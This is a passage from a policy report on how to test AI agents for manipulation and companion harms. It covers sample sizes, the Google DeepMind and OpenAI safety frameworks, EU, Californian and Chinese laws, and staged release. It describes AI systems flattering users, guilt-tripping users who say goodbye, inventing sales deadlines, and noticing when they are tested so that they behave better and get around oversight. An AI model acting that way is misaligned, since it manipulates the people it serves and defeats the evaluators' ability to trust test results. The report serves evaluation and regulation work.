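These figures assume that each test is drawn independently from the situations the agent will meet. Suppose the 3,000 tests are 50 stories, each worded in 60 ways. If the agent's success depends on the story and not the wording, the firm has only 50 independent tests, and the failure rate could be as high as 6 per cent.

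The result is also weaker if the judge misses failures. If a model judge detects only half of the serious errors, finding none in 3,000 tests is still consistent with a true rate of 1 in 500. The firm could estimate the share the judge misses by adding conversations with known errors and counting how many it catches.

### What AI companies test before release

Google DeepMind introduced an upper limit on manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and kept it in version 3.1 of its safety rules, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026). A model reaches this limit, called a critical capability level, if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts. The change must also be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

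The company first runs early warning evaluations, giving the model tools and extra computing power so that the tests don't underestimate what others could do with it. It also sets an alert threshold meant to flag a model before it reaches the critical level. When a model crosses the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. If a model reaches the critical level, an internal body must accept a safety case, which is a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before the company releases the model externally.

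In a post about the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, Google DeepMind (2026) recommends measuring both how often a model attempts manipulation and how well it works. A company representative quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) also mentions evaluations with human participants. These are the right kinds of measurement, but the framework gives no number for a "substantial" change, so someone outside the company couldn't tell which odds ratio would put a model over the limit. Google DeepMind calls this limit exploratory and expects it may change considerably.

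The limit also covers only misuse that could cause large-scale harm. A companion that makes its users feel guilty for leaving would probably fall far below it. Version 3.1 adds a lower level for significant but less than severe harm from biological and similar weapons. It has no such level for manipulation, where many of the likely harms are of this kind.

When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, Google DeepMind may also consider what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google DeepMind's model adds little risk. This reasoning is sensible for a single decision, but if every company uses it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

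OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction by dropping persuasion from its list of tracked risks. Its first framework, from late 2023, covered persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. According to Fortune (2025), the company had said it wouldn't release a model that presented more than a medium risk. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this list with three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

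According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to pass OpenAI's test. Persuasion is clearly measurable, but it may well fail the last condition, which is a fair reason not to treat it like a biological weapon. Its effects on a society would probably build up slowly, and most of the opinion change in the British experiments faded within months.

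OpenAI now handles persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It also restricts political campaigning and lobbying with its models, and investigates misuse. These restrictions and investigations mostly take effect once people are using a model, so they can't show before launch whether a sales agent will invent deadlines. A ban on political use wouldn't prevent a sales agent from doing that either.

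Nine days after this change, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew for flattering users. The old persuasion category would probably not have caught the problem, because flattery leaves people believing what they already believe. After that episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, and in October 2025 it announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, have begun to include such results. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 included sycophancy scores, and its addendum for GPT-5.1 added results on mental health and emotional reliance. Anthropic's cards also include sycophancy results.

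System card tests like these measure what a model tends to do, whereas Google DeepMind's critical level concerns what a model can do. Neither sets a minimum standard for a role, which is understandable because these companies release general models and often don't know whether a customer will use them to book meetings or to comfort widowers. So the firm that assigns the role has to set the minimum standard and test for it.

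### What the law requires

Laws on manipulation and companion agents mostly ban certain conduct or prescribe safeguards. Only some require anyone to measure how an agent behaves.

| Rules | Start | Main content | Measurement required |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | Bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people where significant harm results or is likely | None |
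| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025; voluntary | Developers of the most capable models assess and reduce systemic risks, including harmful manipulation | Model evaluations |
| New York's law on AI companions | November 2025 | Protocol for suicidal users and regular reminders that the companion isn't human | None |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Protocol for suicidal users; notice that the chatbot is artificial | Yearly count of crisis referrals, from July 2027 |
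| China's measures on human-like services | July 2026 | Bans emotional manipulation and induced dependence | Safety assessment before launch and as the service grows |
| California's SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | Safeguards for children who use companion chatbots | Risk assessment before release, and independent audits |

The EU's ban gives companies a reason to test for manipulation but doesn't specify how. Developers that sign the code of practice have to assess harmful manipulation. Google and OpenAI have both signed, so OpenAI still has to do this for the EU although its own framework no longer tracks harmful manipulation. The code focuses on manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. An agent that pressures one tenant could fall under the ban if it caused her significant harm, but it would probably not fall under the code.

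#### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That count is a poor measure of whether the referrals helped. In such a report, the many referrals that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine would make the company look diligent. Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the law doesn't define them. An earlier draft required regular third-party audits, according to a 2025 California State Assembly analysis, but the final text doesn't.

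SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, brings back audits for children's safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that the law is also called Adam's Law, after Raine, and that OpenAI publicly supported it.

*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires operators to assess the risks to children before offering a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. They must summarize any evaluation of each covered harm, including severe psychological harm, and describe the methods. They must also cite the public benchmarks and research they consulted, and if they relied on public benchmarks alone, they must justify that choice. The law comes close to requiring measurement, but it sets no pass mark. Operators with poor results must take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks.

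Operators that admit children must also take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of conduct, including flattering excessively, claiming to have emotions, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and discouraging breaks. Several closely match what Huang and colleagues measured in Eudaimonia, so a similar test could supply part of the evidence.

Under the law, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm may either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis helpline. The law therefore doesn't always require the immediate alert to a parent that the parents of Mathias Habib say should have been sent. If the operator knows that a child has seriously self-harmed or died because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable.

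National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) gives the law's audit deadlines and penalties. The first independent audit is due by January 2029, or before the chatbot's first public release if that is later, and then every two years. An operator also needs an audit before making a change that increases the risk to children. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Business groups called the bill too prescriptive and disproportionately expensive for start-ups, according to a 2026 analysis by the California State Assembly. A small company may indeed struggle to pay for thousands of long test conversations. It would help if several operators shared the cost of tests, and the law already allows one assessment to cover a set of comparable chatbots.

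SB 1119 does little for lonely adults unless an operator chooses to give every user the protections for children instead of determining users' ages.

#### China

China's rules give adults more protection. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence, damage users' real relationships, or use emotional manipulation to lead them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. If a user's life is in danger, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact.

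When a user asks to leave, the service has to stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. This seems to rule out many of the appeals to stay that De Freitas and colleagues found after users said goodbye. A regulator could check compliance with little effort by saying goodbye to each app a few hundred times.

Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch, after a significant technical change, and when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how the provider identifies users in extreme situations, how long people use the service, and how it handles complaints. Usage time is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show whether someone depends on the service or just enjoys it. None of these items directly measures how often the agent manipulates people.

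Fines for serious violations usually run from about $1,500 to $15,000, and can reach $30,000 where the violation endangers lives and does harm. A large company would hardly notice such sums, but authorities can also order it to stop the service, and app stores must check that it has completed its assessment before they list the app.

California's and China's rules on companions don't cover the scheduling agent. California excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or business operations, and China excludes work assistants and customer service. The grieving colleague would have to rely on more general law, such as the EU's ban, but a single guilt-laden message is unlikely to count as significant harm.

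### Objections to thresholds

Critics can fairly call any exact threshold arbitrary. An agent that scores 0.61 isn't meaningfully better than one that scores 0.59, and the difference may be chance. If scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 100 tasks has a margin of error of about 0.06. A firm can allow for this by requiring the lower end of the range to exceed the minimum. If the minimum is 0.60, the agent would need an average above about 0.66.

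A firm can also set a maximum error rate by working backwards from the harm it would tolerate. Suppose a companion has 100,000 users, and 0.15 per cent of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT. That makes 150 people a week, or 7,800 cases a year. If the companion made serious errors in 1 in 100 cases, it would fail 78 times a year; at 1 in 1,000, it would fail about eight times. Lonely adults may be at higher risk than ChatGPT's users, so the real numbers could be higher. People will still disagree about whether eight failures a year is acceptable, but they will be discussing how many people the companion fails rather than an abstract error rate. A service with ten times as many users would need an error rate ten times lower to keep the same number of failures.

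Once a threshold matters commercially, developers will train their agents to pass the test, and scores may rise without conduct improving. Yu and colleagues saw a mild form of this when their full set of rewards raised the ratings given by GPT-4o much more than those given by people. Private tests like the one Huang and colleagues used help if testers replace the questions regularly.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. Google DeepMind's framework has a separate level for models that can discover and use details of their setting and get around basic oversight, and it requires periodic risk assessments for any model that reaches that level. Testers can make a test harder to recognise by starting from real messages, as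 Eudaimonia does, though a language model might still notice cues that people miss.

Comparing test results with real use can show whether a test predicts an agent's behaviour, even if nobody knows whether the model recognised the test. Suppose an agent makes no serious errors in 3,000 test conversations, but reviewers find 12 serious errors in the first 3,000 real conversations that users agreed to share. The test has failed to predict ordinary use, whether because the model recognised it or because the testers wrote unrealistic scenarios.

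Developers that grade themselves have an interest in passing. In response, California has adopted two further laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards of independence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argues in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry can't "simply grade its own homework".

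An audit may still cover less than its name suggests. Under SB 1119, the auditor certifies under penalty of perjury whether the operator has established and followed policies that comply with the law, but a chatbot could follow a weak policy perfectly. Evaluators would learn more by running their own conversations with the finished product and recruiting people from groups whose results averages tend to hide. They should also be able to publish poor results, because an evaluator who depends on the developer for the next contract shares some of the developer's interests.

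### Releasing in stages and watching afterwards

Tests before release can't cover everything, so a cautious firm starts with few users. Google DeepMind's framework includes the scale of a release in the risk, since a small or private one can do less damage. A limited release quickly exposes common faults, but not rare ones. If the companion starts with 10,000 people and 0.15 per cent of them are in crisis each week, the firm will see about 60 such cases in four weeks. Even if it handles all of them well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5 per cent by the rule of three (3/60). Simulated crises therefore have to supply most of the evidence before the firm expands the service.

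A staged release also lets the firm test the new version against the old one by randomly giving each to half of the first users. The firm can then compare complaints, the agent's emotional appeals after users say goodbye, and users' later judgement of the advice they got. It should decide beforehand which result will stop the expansion and who can order the stop, because enthusiastic user ratings make it tempting to explain away a bad sign.

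Developers should run propensity tests on every update that reaches users, because an update can change how an agent treats them without making it more capable, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment when a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and when this could undermine the case that the risks are acceptable. That rule suits a limit on capability, but it could miss a change in behavior alone.

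Monitoring reduces users' privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that, to detect suicidal users, an operator may have to analyse conversations and store sensitive information about mental health. Users of an AI companion may also confide less if they know that staff could read their messages. The operator could limit the intrusion by having software scan conversations, showing reviewers only the flagged passages without names, and deleting the rest of the analysis soon afterwards. For less urgent matters, such as flattery by the agent, a sample of conversations from consenting users is enough, although these users may not be representative of the rest.

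Conversation logs also miss reports from people who don't have an account. SB 1119 requires operators that allow child users to let third parties report incidents that concern a child's safety, so a teacher or a friend could report a chatbot they have never used. A firm that deploys a scheduling agent needs a similar way for everyone the agent writes to to report problems, and it should count those complaints separately from its customers' ratings. If 2 per cent of recipients complain about one version and 4 per cent about the next, the firm has a reason to restore the older version even if its managers prefer the new one.
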